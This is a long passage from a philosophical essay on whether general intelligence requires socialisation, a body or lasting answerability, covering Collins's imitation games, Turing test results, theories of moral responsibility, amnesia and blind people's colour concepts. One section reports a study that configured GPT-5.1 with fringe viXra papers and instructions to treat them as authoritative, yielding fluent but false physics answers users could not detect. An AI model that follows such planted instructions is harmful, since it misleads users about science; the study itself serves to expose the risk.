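Collins allowed that a computer could join any human society through conversation alone if engineers could reproduce what the human brain does by some other route. He thought the burden was on others to show that it would also need a generalised body. In 2020 he judged deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, promising but "not there yet".

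LLMs are now an example of the kind Selinger asked for, because they are fluent and many of them have no sensors. They also fit Collins's account of the body better than Dreyfus's, since only the people they learned from had bodies. They fit the rest of Collins's view less well, because he thought a learner could do without most of the body as long as it spent time among the people it learned from, and LLMs seem to have become fluent without doing so.

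### A sociologist among physicists

Collins had tested interactional expertise on himself. In 1972 he first interviewed physicists looking for gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years going to nearly all their conferences and talking physics with them over meals. He could not do their calculations or build their equipment.

An argument in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the American detector LIGO, shows what Collins had learned. Barish told him that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level LIGO needed, so all that remained was to build the same thing with four-kilometre arms. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of increasing the light in the instrument that the larger detector would require. It had not. Collins asked whether adding it could introduce noise that the prototype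 had never revealed. Barish agreed that it could, though he thought such noise would be tedious to remove and not a fundamental problem. Someone who had only memorised facts about LIGO would probably not have found this weak point in the middle of a conversation.

In a test that Nature reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another such physicist answered by email. Nine more specialists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, reports that seven of them could not tell which set was his and two thought that he was the physicist. (Some retellings exaggerate the result, such as the blog post *Scientific Expert or Not. Does it matter?*, which states that seven of the nine chose Collins's answers.) The rules helped him, because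 they excluded mathematics and personal questions such as who had supervised his doctorate, and the organisers edited out signs of personal style. These limits were reasonable in a test of technical understanding, but he passed as a physicist only within them.

He took a harder test in 2015, after several years of less contact with the field. Several groups of people answered its eight questions, and markers scored each answer from one to four without knowing who had given it.

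| Who answered | Score out of 32 from gravitational-wave physicists | Score out of 32 from social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists (average) | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department (average) | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work (average) | 17 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins well above scientists with physics degrees who worked close to the field but not in it. The markers new to the subject could hardly tell anyone apart.

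Collins also found out how quickly this expertise goes out of date. One question was why engineers might put a detector underground, and he was sure that the physicists had got it wrong. He believed that the main benefit was protection from changes in air density caused by the wind, which had been the accepted view when he was close to the field. Physicists had since concluded that tiny seismic ripples in the ground mattered much more, but he hadn't heard this because he no longer had lunch with them.

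### Did the Turing test prediction fail?

Collins and Dreyfus agreed that intelligence requires tacit knowledge and that formal rules can't supply it. They disagreed about whether people get it mainly through their bodies or from each other. In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, Collins (2008) made the testable claim that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test unless someone found a way to embed it in "lived social life". He said that nobody had any idea how to do this, but that the machine would probably need only a minimal body. In 2016 he still called fluent speech by computers "a distant dream".

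Within a decade, AI systems could pass as human in a short conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran two controlled experiments with separate groups of participants. Each participant talked for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. A system as convincing as a human would be chosen about half the time. With instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, GPT-4.5 was chosen as the person 73% of the time and LLaMa-3.1 56%. GPT-4o, a baseline without the persona, was chosen only 21% of the time, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's remarks back into questions.

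These numbers suggest that the persona mattered a lot. LLaMa-3.1 and GPT-4o date from the same year, and it is hard to believe that one understood people so much better than the other. Chatbots tend to sound like chatbots by default, and the persona instructions were meant to prevent that. This makes the result less impressive as a measure of intelligence, but Collins's prediction still fails. A person who wants to pass as a member of another group also has to be told, or work out, how its members talk, and GPT-4.5 could pass when instructed to.

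The better defence is that the test was poorly designed. Nearly a quarter of the participants mistook ELIZA for a person, so five minutes of chat can't distinguish people from machines very well. Collins's own results also show that much depends on the judges, since specialists separated good answers from bad ones and newcomers did not. However, the participants in Jones and Bergen's experiments had relevant experience, because they were judging whether someone was an ordinary person, and every adult has dealt with ordinary people for decades.

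Collins had also favoured more demanding tests, including the Winograd Schema Challenge. He cited earlier programs' failure on it as evidence that AI lacked socialisation, but LLMs have since beaten it. Expert judges might still identify an LLM in a much longer test, and a five-minute test doesn't show whether an AI agent could keep up a working relationship for months. But if a test counts as well designed only when machines fail it, no result could disprove the prediction.

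Collins could instead say that LLMs passed because their training did embed them in social life, in a way. People wrote the text, and it contains their jokes, quarrels, apologies and shop talk. This is more plausible on his theory than on Dreyfus's, because Collins always insisted that a language carries tacit knowledge of the practices it describes. In the 2024 paper he partly takes this view, saying that LLMs succeed because they come closer to socialisation than any earlier kind of AI. But in 2008 he had meant more than reading by "lived social life", since he said nobody knew how to give it to a computer, and computers could already be given text. It is probably fairest to say that his prediction failed as he made it, but that the idea behind it, that fluency comes from immersion in a community's language and not from rules, did better than almost anything else critics of AI were saying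 at the time.

### Reading without an upbringing

Collins (2016) argued in *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment* that a disembodied but socialised agent raises interesting questions, whereas a human being with a body and no socialisation is unimaginable. LLMs are disembodied, so the question is whether they are socialised. In 2024 Collins concluded that they have missed the most important part of socialisation.

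Collins uses "primary socialisation" to mean what happens in the family, where a small child learns to speak and picks up basic moral ideas. School and work come later. An LLM skips the family stage and starts with written language, taking in respectable and deranged writing alike. Collins speculates that children get their first idea of truth when the adults around them keep calling the same object by the same name. If adults called a rattle by a different name each day, the child would never learn to name things, and perhaps would never learn that there is a stable world to describe. He thinks families and research groups both work because they restrict what a newcomer hears and because their members trust each other, whereas the internet lacks both the restriction and the trust.

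He connected this with mistakes ChatGPT had made about him. When he asked it who he was, it listed six books as his. One had the wrong title and date, one did not seem to exist, and two were books by other people with their titles altered. He thought ChatGPT had no idea it was doing anything wrong, because it did not know what truth was.

To answer the objection that the real trouble is a lack of consciousness, Collins imagines a newborn baby that is conscious and can miraculously read, but has the internet in place of a family. He thinks it would be no better off than an LLM, because it would have no guidance on what to believe. The thought experiment usefully separates upbringing from consciousness, but it relies on our intuition about a creature nobody has observed. The same intuition would have led us to predict that such a baby could never learn to converse sensibly, but LLMs have learned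 to do so.

AI companies try to make up for the missing childhood after a model has learned from text. People rate its answers, and further training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation, with programmers as "surrogate parents". He doubts that it can replace a real upbringing, and suggests that a machine with a humanlike moral sense would have to grow up in a family, as researchers once tried with chimpanzees. Children have to start with the family because babies can't read, but Collins offers no evidence that the order matters to a neural network.

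A referee told Collins that the paper was out of date before it appeared, because a newer version of ChatGPT did not repeat the mistakes about his books. Collins answered that one good reply proves little, and that a company could fix book titles by checking them against a list. If there was a deeper solution, he wanted to know how it worked, because that would teach us something about socialisation. He also admitted that he was not up to date with AI and would fail an imitation game on the subject. By his own standards, he was judging the field without interactional expertise in it, though he can fairly claim to be an expert on what the machines were imitating.

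Collins writes that intelligence needs moral integrity because people can't build up knowledge together unless they trust each other. This is convincing for a scientific community, which would soon collapse if everyone invented their results, but it doesn't follow that each member needs integrity to be intelligent. A scientist who fakes data may be extremely clever, and may even need to be to avoid getting caught. In his work on the body, Collins had criticised Dreyfus for demanding of every individual what only the community needs, and here he comes close to doing the same.

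### Knowing what to ignore

The more troubling gap is in judging whom to take seriously. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the search for gravitational waves, published a paper that claimed to link his old detections to bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked physicists about it, he found that he was the only person who had read it. The paper looked respectable to an outsider, but physicists ignored it because Weber's reputation had sunk so low. Collins found that he was losing the ability to make such judgements. He read emails from 45 physicists in the days after LIGO's first detection in 2015, but he had a rough sense of only 20 of them and often couldn't tell how seriously to take the others.

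An LLM has never spent time with any of them. It can learn from what people write about each other's reliability, including the story of Weber's paper now that Collins has published it. But communities probably leave much of this kind of knowledge out of print, if only out of tact.

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, tried to show how much damage the gap could do. They set up two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, each with ten papers from viXra, an online archive that hosts work outside mainstream science. One version dealt with gravitational waves and the other with the fine structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. Two experts marked the answers out of ten. When asked whether gravitational waves exist, the ordinary model got 7 and 9 for answering yes, and the fringe version got 1 and 0 for answering that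 they were not ripples in spacetime. On whether a deeper law of physics can explain the fine structure constant, the ordinary model got 6 and 10 and the fringe version got 1 and 1. The altered models were as fluent as the original, and a user could not have noticed the change.

This is persuasive as a warning about misuse, since the whole job took a few days and required no access to the model's inner workings. It is much weaker evidence that LLMs can't tell fringe science from the mainstream, because the researchers had instructed the altered models to treat the ten papers as authoritative and not to compare them with anything else. A model that could tell the difference could still make strange claims about gravity under those instructions. The ordinary GPT-5.1, which had no such instructions, mostly sided with the mainstream.

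Two other questions from the same study test judgement more directly. Collins asked a panel of LLMs to write up a supposed LIGO detection of a neutron star with ten times the mass of the sun, spiralling into a black hole of a thousand solar masses. Only one or two of the write-ups mentioned that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 suns, and none mentioned that the signal from such a heavy pair would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. When he asked about an unusual type of wave, some of the suggestions required turning a detector with arms several kilometres long to face another way, which is impossible.

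Years among physicists would prevent mistakes like these, so the mistakes support Collins better than the fringe papers do. However, the request was to write up the finding, not to check it, and a nervous research student might also have done so. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.1, and newer models may well catch the impossible neutron star, because the mass limit is in textbooks. The manipulation with fringe papers would be harder to prevent, since it exploits a model's willingness to follow instructions, which customers want.

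### Using a culture and taking part in it

Researchers also argue from human evolution that intelligence is social. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), argues that our species owes its success less to individual cleverness than to cumulative culture, in which each generation inherits techniques and improves some of them. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in the Australian interior in 1861 while eating nardoo, a fern that local people lived on safely. Henrich thinks they skipped preparation steps that make the fern harmless, and that even an intelligent person could not easily guess what those steps were for.

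Like Pothos and Widdows's point about written knowledge, Henrich's argument is favorable to LLMs in one respect, because a system that had read the recipe might have saved the explorers, if somebody had written it down. The psychologist Michael Tomasello instead emphasizes shared intentionality, the ability to form a goal together and to know that it is a joint one. He thinks this ability sets people apart. A one-year-old will point at a dog simply so that someone else will look at it too. On his account, sharing attention and goals in this way makes human culture possible, so a system that has only the results of culture would lack what produced them.

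Collins and Evans similarly suggest that the language of people who only talk about a practice would wither or become distorted without regular contact with those who do it. The same might happen to the language of LLMs that read only each other's output. But people normally depend on others in this way too. Collins needed the physicists, and no physicist could have built LIGO alone, so relying on a community can't by itself disqualify an individual from being intelligent.

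Dreyfus's discussion of gifts, based on the work of the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, offers a good test of whether a system is taking part in a society or just drawing on what others have made. In the society Bourdieu described, giving back an identical present at once amounts to refusing the original gift, while giving a different one later is correct. A person who has mastered the custom can also introduce a new kind of gift or a new occasion for giving, and the others will recognise afterwards that it was right. Dreyfus thought that a computer with a store of facts about gifts would not even understand such an innovation.

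Claude's part in the Riemann proof seems to pass a version of this test, since it helped produce something new that mathematicians accepted. Alpöge and Claude also worked on the same problem, although it is hard to say whether they shared a goal in Tomasello's sense or whether Alpöge had a goal and Claude had instructions. A proof is valid whoever produced it, but whether an unexpected gift is generous, presumptuous or insulting depends partly on who gives it and on their history with the recipient.

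## The view that a general intelligence must be answerable over time

A promise, like a gift, depends on who makes it. If the engineering consultant tells a client that the revised drawings will arrive on Friday, this is worth little unless someone on Friday will have to produce them or explain why they are late. Philosophers who write about responsibility think that much of human life depends on arrangements like this, and their work suggests an argument about AGI:

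1. Human social life runs on promises, blame, apology and trust.
2. Anyone who takes part in these must be answerable later for what they did.
3. Only a continuing self with a history can be answerable later.
4. So a system without a continuing self and a history lacks an ability that humans have.

The premises so far do not concern intelligence. To conclude that such a system is not an AGI, one has to add the premise that the ability it lacks is part of the breadth of human intelligence, as reasoning and learning are. Most of the philosophers whose work supports the earlier premises were not writing about machines, and probably few of them would accept this one.

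### Resentment, apology and assertion

The claim about social life owes most to the British philosopher P. F. Strawson and his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson pointed out how much we care about the attitudes behind what people do to us. An accidental injury may hurt as much as one inflicted out of contempt, but we resent the contemptuous one far more. He called resentment, gratitude and similar responses reactive attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, he thought they involve a demand that other people treat us with due regard. The Open University's notes on the essay distinguish attitudes we have on our own behalf from those we have on behalf of others. Strawson added a third group, directed at ourselves, that includes guilt, remorse and a sense of obligation.

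We drop our resentment for two different reasons. Someone who couldn't have foreseen the harm has an excuse, but we still expect regard from them in future. Small children and people with certain severe mental illnesses are exempt, because we can't reasonably demand regard from them at all. Strawson thought that we take an "objective attitude" towards someone who is exempt, and see them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Developers treat a misbehaving model in much the same way, since they retrain it and few of them resent it.

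Strawson's essay deals less with time, but the philosopher Michael McKenna later described responsibility as a conversation with several stages. Someone does something that matters morally, another person responds with blame, and the first person then accounts for what they did, perhaps by apologising. Suppose the consultant left the wind load out of a calculation and the client complains. A chatbot will usually apologise at once. But a person who apologises normally conveys both that they regret what they did and that they will try not to do it again. If the system retains nothing from the conversation, it cannot make the second part true.

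The American philosopher Robert Brandom extended this kind of answerability from promises to ordinary statements. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he argued that to assert something is to take on a commitment, and that listeners keep score of what a speaker is committed to and entitled to say. An engineer who says that a bridge will hold forty tonnes is also committed to its holding thirty. She has to give reasons if someone challenges her, and a colleague who repeats her claim can refer the challenge back to her. A parrot trained to say "red" when it sees something red makes the right noise but asserts nothing, because it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green.

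Brandom's account could connect answerability to intelligence. If reasoning means managing commitments of this kind, a system that can't have commitments can't reason either, however sensible its output looks. LLMs are much better than the parrot at working out what follows from what they have written, and they often withdraw a claim when someone shows that it contradicts another. But they may lack the commitment itself, since it isn't clear that anyone has let the client down when the consultant's claim turns out to be false. These commitments need not last long, though. Two strangers on a train can argue properly for ten minutes and never meet again, so Brandom's account supports requiring some continuity, but hardly a lifelong history.

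### Giving reasons and taking the blame

The philosopher David Shoemaker argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that "responsible" covers three different things, and that a full theory has to explain them all. An attitude or action is attributable to you if it shows something about your character. You are answerable for it if people can ask what reasons you had. You are accountable for it if they can also sanction you, for example by showing resentment, when you violate the basic demands of a relationship. In everyday speech, people use "accountable" for both of the last two.

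Shoemaker illustrates these with examples from family life. A mother may go on loving a son who has become a serial killer, though she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks her love reveals something about her, but that asking her to justify it would be pointless. George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, although she has hinted more and more forcefully that she would like something else. She is disappointed and stops hinting. If she found out that he was having several affairs, she might attack him with a golf club. Shoemaker takes George to be merely answerable for the carnations but accountable for the affairs.

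Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She imagines Martha finally losing her temper over the flowers and asking George why he bothers. Martha is now expressing resentment, but nothing about George has changed, so it would be strange if he had acquired a new kind of responsibility. Smith thinks the affairs deserve a harsher response simply because they are worse.

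If Smith is right, the consultant may need less than the argument assumes. She holds that people are responsible for whatever reflects their own judgement about reasons, because that is what others can ask them to defend. The consultant can say why it chose steel over concrete, and will change its mind if the client has a better argument. It may make up these reasons afterwards, but people may do this too. Smith discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that the justifications people give for moral judgements are often rationalisations, and replies that quick intuitions can still embody judgements about reasons. Whether the consultant has judgements in this sense depends partly on what happens inside it, and a longer personal history wouldn't settle that.

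### Responsibility and where one's values came from

Other philosophers do connect responsibility with the past. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible when they act from a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone under hypnosis fails the first condition, because they would do the same thing whatever reasons there were against it. Someone who has been brainwashed into having new desires might respond to reasons well, but Fischer and Ravizza think the mechanism doesn't belong to that person in the right way. To own it, a person must at some point have taken responsibility for it.

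In Alfred Mele's best-known example, Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that many things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and approves of her new life whenever she thinks about it. Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, though nothing in their present psychology distinguishes them.

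In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), University of Helsinki philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä apply this to machines. Most arguments against robot responsibility rest on a capacity that robots lack, and roboticists then promise to build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this reply by supposing that engineers have already built robots with all of these capacities, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own values. They argue that such a robot would still not be responsible, because its makers gave it the values it reflects with. Mele calls a value compelled if a person can't get rid of it and did not arrange to have it. He allows that a being could have compelled values from the moment it came into existence, and Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in this position.

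*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) concludes that robots, as products of engineering, can't have the autonomy that moral responsibility requires. On this view, learning doesn't give them that autonomy, because a robot needs an objective, such as a reward to maximise, before it has any motivation to learn. Engineers supply that objective, and it shapes everything the robot learns later. The paper adds that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible as members of a team with humans either.

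The obvious objection is that nobody chooses their genes or parents. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters, not whether it came from outside us. They imagine a soldier's son who grows up with his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary, then grows uneasy about the killing and, after a long crisis, becomes a peace activist. People can sometimes abandon the values they grew up with, but Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could.

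It is not clear that human upbringing passes their test, though. A baby wants food, warmth and company before it has any control over what it wants, and it could hardly learn without such wants. Nobody programmed these wants, but Hakli and Mäkelä themselves say that compulsion doesn't need an agent behind it. When the mercenary turned against his father's values, even he must have relied on something he hadn't chosen, perhaps a dislike of seeing people suffer. If starting with motives that one cannot shed rules out responsibility, then probably no one is responsible. Some philosophers accept that conclusion. Others conclude that Beth is as responsible as anyone else, since we all get our values in ways we don't fully control.

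Training an LLM also differs from writing a program. Developers don't write the model's values line by line, and the results often surprise them. Once the model is in use, there is usually no training reward for it to pursue. In these ways training is more like an upbringing, though developers control more of what goes into a model than any parent controls of what a child hears. Beth's brainwashers replaced values she already held, but a model has no earlier values for the first round of training to replace. Retraining a finished model to have different values would be closer to what happened to her.

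The mercenary still has one advantage over most LLMs, which is that he could change his mind and stay changed. A user may talk a model out of an opinion in an afternoon, but unless something preserves the change, the model will return to the old opinion in its next conversation. This is a much better reason for linking responsibility to a continuing history than the fact that engineers made the system, though engineers could make such changes last.

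None of this bears directly on intelligence. Beth loses her autonomy in Mele's story, but she doesn't become less intelligent. Hakli and Mäkelä grant their robot every mental capacity but deny that it is responsible. If they are right, a machine could have all the capacities of general intelligence and still not be responsible, because of how it acquired them.

### Punishment and suffering

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow reached the same conclusion about machines by considering punishment. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he asked who would be to blame if a weapon that chose its own targets committed a war crime. If the weapon really makes its own choices, it seems unfair to blame the programmers, who couldn't predict them, or the commanding officer, who didn't control them. That leaves the machine, but Sparrow argued that we can hold someone responsible only if we can at least imagine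 punishing or rewarding them.

Sparrow took the idea of punishing a machine seriously. An army could dock the robot's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it. But he assumed that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that moves us. If we later found out that the robot was innocent, we would have to feel that we had done it a serious wrong and owed it compensation. Sparrow believed that no machine would ever meet this standard. He compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders don't control but are too young to answer for them.

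Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, looks at it from the victims' side. People who have been wronged often want someone punished, and as robots do more of the harm, there may be nobody who deserves punishment. Danaher thinks this gap would be much harder to close than gaps in legal liability. An insurer can compensate a family whoever was at fault, but the family can't fairly take out its anger on the insurer.

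The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues, without relying on punishment, that a system that feels nothing can't act for moral reasons. In her 2021 article "Moral zombies", she imagines a being that behaves as a moral person would but feels nothing, and argues that algorithms are roughly like this. She holds that someone must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it, and that to a system without feeling, values are only items on a list with numbers attached.

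Véliz's argument is closer to one about intelligence than Sparrow's is, because she says the machine fails to understand something. It resembles Haugeland's claim that only a reader who can be embarrassed understands embarrassment, and it has the same weakness. An LLM can say which of two injuries is likely to hurt more, why a patient might hide the pain, and what a decent person would do about it. If it still lacks an understanding of pain, the lack doesn't show in its judgements. What it lacks could well be experience, in which case Véliz's argument is about consciousness. Her condition also doesn't require a long history, since a being that first felt pain yesterday would meet it.

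Punishment is also only one part of holding people to account. After a mistake, a client mostly wants the consultant to explain it, correct it and give some assurance that it won't happen again, none of which requires anyone to suffer. The philosopher Moritz Schlick went further in 1930 and argued that the responsible party is whoever we need to influence to get better behaviour in future. By that standard, a trainable model is an excellent candidate. But the standard is too broad because, as Strawson noticed, we blame people for what they have already done to us, and not only to improve them.

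Sparrow also separates responsibility from intelligence. He imagines a machine with intellectual capacities equal to ours and still doubts that it could suffer in the way punishment requires.

### Companies

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group, such as a company, can meet the three conditions they set for holding an agent responsible, though it has no feelings of its own and no single body. An agent must face a choice between better and worse options, be able to judge them, and have enough control to choose between them. Their argument is a problem for the view that only a being with feelings can be responsible.

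Pettit uses an example to show that a company's judgement is not only the sum of its members' judgements. Three workers who own a firm must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a device to protect against electric shocks. Each thinks they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss.

| | Is the danger serious? | Does the device work? | Can we afford it? | Give up the pay rise? |
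|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Second worker | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third worker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the firm goes by majority votes, it will accept all three reasons for buying the device and then refuse to buy it. To be consistent, it must either buy a device that none of its three members wants or reject a reason that most of them accept. List and Pettit conclude that a group able to defend its decisions needs a point of view that doesn't always follow its members' views. They conclude that outsiders can therefore hold the group itself to account.

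Hakli and Mäkelä disagree and place the responsibility with the firm's members. The members set up the firm for their own purposes and chose how it makes decisions, and it can act only when they do. Even its independent point of view exists because they want it to. But Hakli and Mäkelä admit that this reasoning does not fully apply to robots, which can at some point act without continuous human control. In terms of control, the consultant might therefore have a better claim to responsibility than the firm that employs it.

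Companies are an imperfect example for List and Pettit's supporters, because they are made up of people who have feelings. When a company apologises for a disaster, its directors may be ashamed, and a fine hurts its shareholders. A company run entirely by software would be a better test, but it is hard to predict how people would react to an apology from one. Still, we don't usually check whether any director feels remorse before we hold a company to its contracts.

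Companies do support the claim that answerability needs continuity. All of a company's employees may leave over forty years, but its name, records, debts and assets remain, so a customer knows where to take a complaint. This is much less continuity than a human life has. If it is enough, "a continuing self" in the argument may mean little more than a lasting identity with a reliable record and assets to pay with.

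### Is keeping a promise an ability or a status?

Chen and colleagues would not dispute most of this, because they treat autonomy as a matter of moral responsibility rather than intelligence. That is justified if being answerable is a status that other people confer. But if it is an ability that most human adults have, they need to explain why it doesn't count as part of general intelligence.

Keeping a promise seems to involve both ability and acceptance by other people. The person has to judge whether they can do the thing, remember it or write it down, resist better offers, and notice when a change of plan means they should warn someone. Some people are much better at this than others. But other people also have to treat the promise as binding. In many countries a seventeen-year-old can't sign a binding contract the day before her eighteenth birthday but can the next day, though her abilities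 haven't changed. *Holding others responsible* quotes the philosopher Gary Watson's remark that one is always responsible "to others for something", and those others have some say in whom they hold responsible.

The status can even move from one party to another by agreement. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens answer Sparrow by suggesting that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. They call this "blank check" responsibility. If a general signed such an agreement, neither the general's intelligence nor the robot's would change.

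Philosophers disagree about how far being responsible depends on the community. On one reading of Strawson, there are no facts about who is responsible apart from our practice of holding people responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an awkward consequence of this view, which is that no community could be wrong about whom it blames, even a village that put its pigs on trial. R. Jay Wallace takes a middle position. He thinks responsibility depends on our practices, but these have to be fair, and it isn't fair to blame someone who can't understand and respond to moral criticism.

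Wallace's position seems the most reasonable, and it implies that the ability comes before the status. If a community refused promises from a system that always kept them, it would be withholding a status, perhaps for good reasons, but the system would be no less able. A footballer no team will pick can still be good at taking penalties. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, questions the usual exclusion of robots from Strawson's moral community, arguing that we demand less of members in everyday practice than philosophers do in their theories. If the exclusion is a mistake, people could correct it without changing the robots.

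People can also clearly be intelligent without being morally responsible. The people Strawson exempts include anyone wholly lacking in moral sense, and such a person might be a brilliant engineer. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* describes research by Jennifer Stellar and Robb Willer in which people rated someone who had acted immorally as less competent, especially socially, even though they said that moral character should be irrelevant to job performance. This habit of judgment could make us too ready to believe that intelligence requires responsibility. The habit may have some basis, since people who treat others badly may be worse at understanding them, and social understanding is part of intelligence.

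### Amnesia

Cases of amnesia let us examine what happens to a person's intelligence when they can no longer keep track of their commitments. In 1953 surgeons treating 27-year-old Henry Molaison for epilepsy removed parts of his brain that are essential for forming new memories. Afterwards he could hold a sensible conversation, but soon after his attention moved elsewhere he would forget both the conversation and the other person. William Scoville and Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that he scored 112 on a standard intelligence test, compared with 104 before the operation.

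Molaison could have made a promise and meant it, but he couldn't have kept it the following week without a note or someone to remind him. Nobody concluded that he had stopped being a general intelligence. This is good evidence that the ability to keep one's commitments over time without help is not part of general intelligence. It is weaker evidence about what is needed to develop general intelligence, since he had 27 years of ordinary memories and relationships before the operation.

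Molaison also remained partly answerable. If he had been rude to a nurse in the morning, she could have told him about it in the afternoon, and he could have said whether he thought it was justified and apologised if not. Smith notes that a demand for reasons can make sense even when the person no longer remembers them. The nurse would also have known whom to tell, because Molaison had one body and one name, and the people around him remembered what he had done. He still had a history, though he had lost much of his access to it. An LLM that starts afresh for each user may have neither a history nor access to one, so his case doesn't show that a system with no continuing identity could be answerable.

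In a comment at Daily Nous on the article by Chen and colleagues, David Duffy compared LLMs to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder often linked to heavy drinking, because LLMs don't recall previous conversations. He didn't think such a deficit stops anyone from being generally intelligent. The comparison is fair but limited. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly argues against placing minds on a single scale of intelligence, and without such a scale, lacking one ability can't by itself cancel out the others.

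But we make allowances for an injured person that we might not make when defining a technology. Nobody would have hired Molaison to manage the construction of a bridge, however well he did on the test. If AGI means a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work of a healthy adult, that work includes making commitments in March and honouring them in November, and a system that can't do this doesn't qualify. But the missing ability is to remember, plan and follow through, which an employer could test without deciding whether the system deserves blame, has feelings or acquired its values in the right way.

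## Can a mind understand the physical world without a body?

An employer could also test whether the engineering consultant understands physical things, such as by asking it which of two beams will sag more. Those who think intelligence needs a body expect a system that has only read about beams to get some of these questions wrong. Researchers have looked for such errors in people who lack a sense or a limb, LLMs that learned from text, and robots whose networks learned language before they learned to move.

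### Colour and animals without sight

The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow but might think "yellow" meant how the flowers feel to the touch. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, and several colleagues have tested this idea.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and a sighted comparison group to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. Agreement between the two groups on which animals belonged together was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Sighted people put the polar bear, sheep and swan in a white pile and the pig and flamingo in a pink one, but the blind participants did not sort them this way.

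The participants also ordered animals by size. The average order was nearly the same in both groups, but individual blind people made fewer distinctions. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted ranked bears above cows.

The result for colour is odd. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they learned about appearance mainly from descriptions. Kim and her colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Their blind participants thought bats had the texture of mammals and the shape of birds, which is a sensible guess about a mammal that flies. This kind of inference doesn't work for colour, since knowing that something is a mammal doesn't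 tell you whether it is black or white. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition of typical animal colors*, disputed part of this. If their title is right, the colour result is weaker evidence against learning from descriptions than it looks, because people can find a colour easy to name and still rarely mention it, as with the black of a crow.

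*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a second study by the same laboratory, which used three experiments to test what 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people understood about colour in general. Only half of the blind participants said bananas are usually yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought two books were less likely to match. They made similar judgements about gems and gadgets from an imaginary island. They also gave similar explanations, for example that a stop sign has its colour by convention or so that drivers notice it.

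Many of the blind participants didn't know that bananas are yellow but understood what colour is for and when it varies, which is nearly the reverse of what Locke expected. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny says that conversation conveys this deeper understanding better than it conveys arbitrary facts. The finding counts against both a constitutive and a developmental requirement for sight, at least for this kind of understanding. It doesn't show that blind people know what yellow looks like.

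### Actions without arms

Some neuroscientists have held that we recognise other people's actions by silently imitating them. On this theory, when you see someone wave, your brain prepares the same movement, and you recognise the action because you know what you would be doing. The theory became popular after researchers found that macaques have mirror neurons, which are active both when the monkey acts and when it watches the same action. The theory implies that people who have never had arms should have trouble making sense of arm movements.

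In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) reported eight experiments in which people born with missing or very short arms could perceive, predict and remember arm actions as efficiently as anyone else. There was some variation between these individuals.

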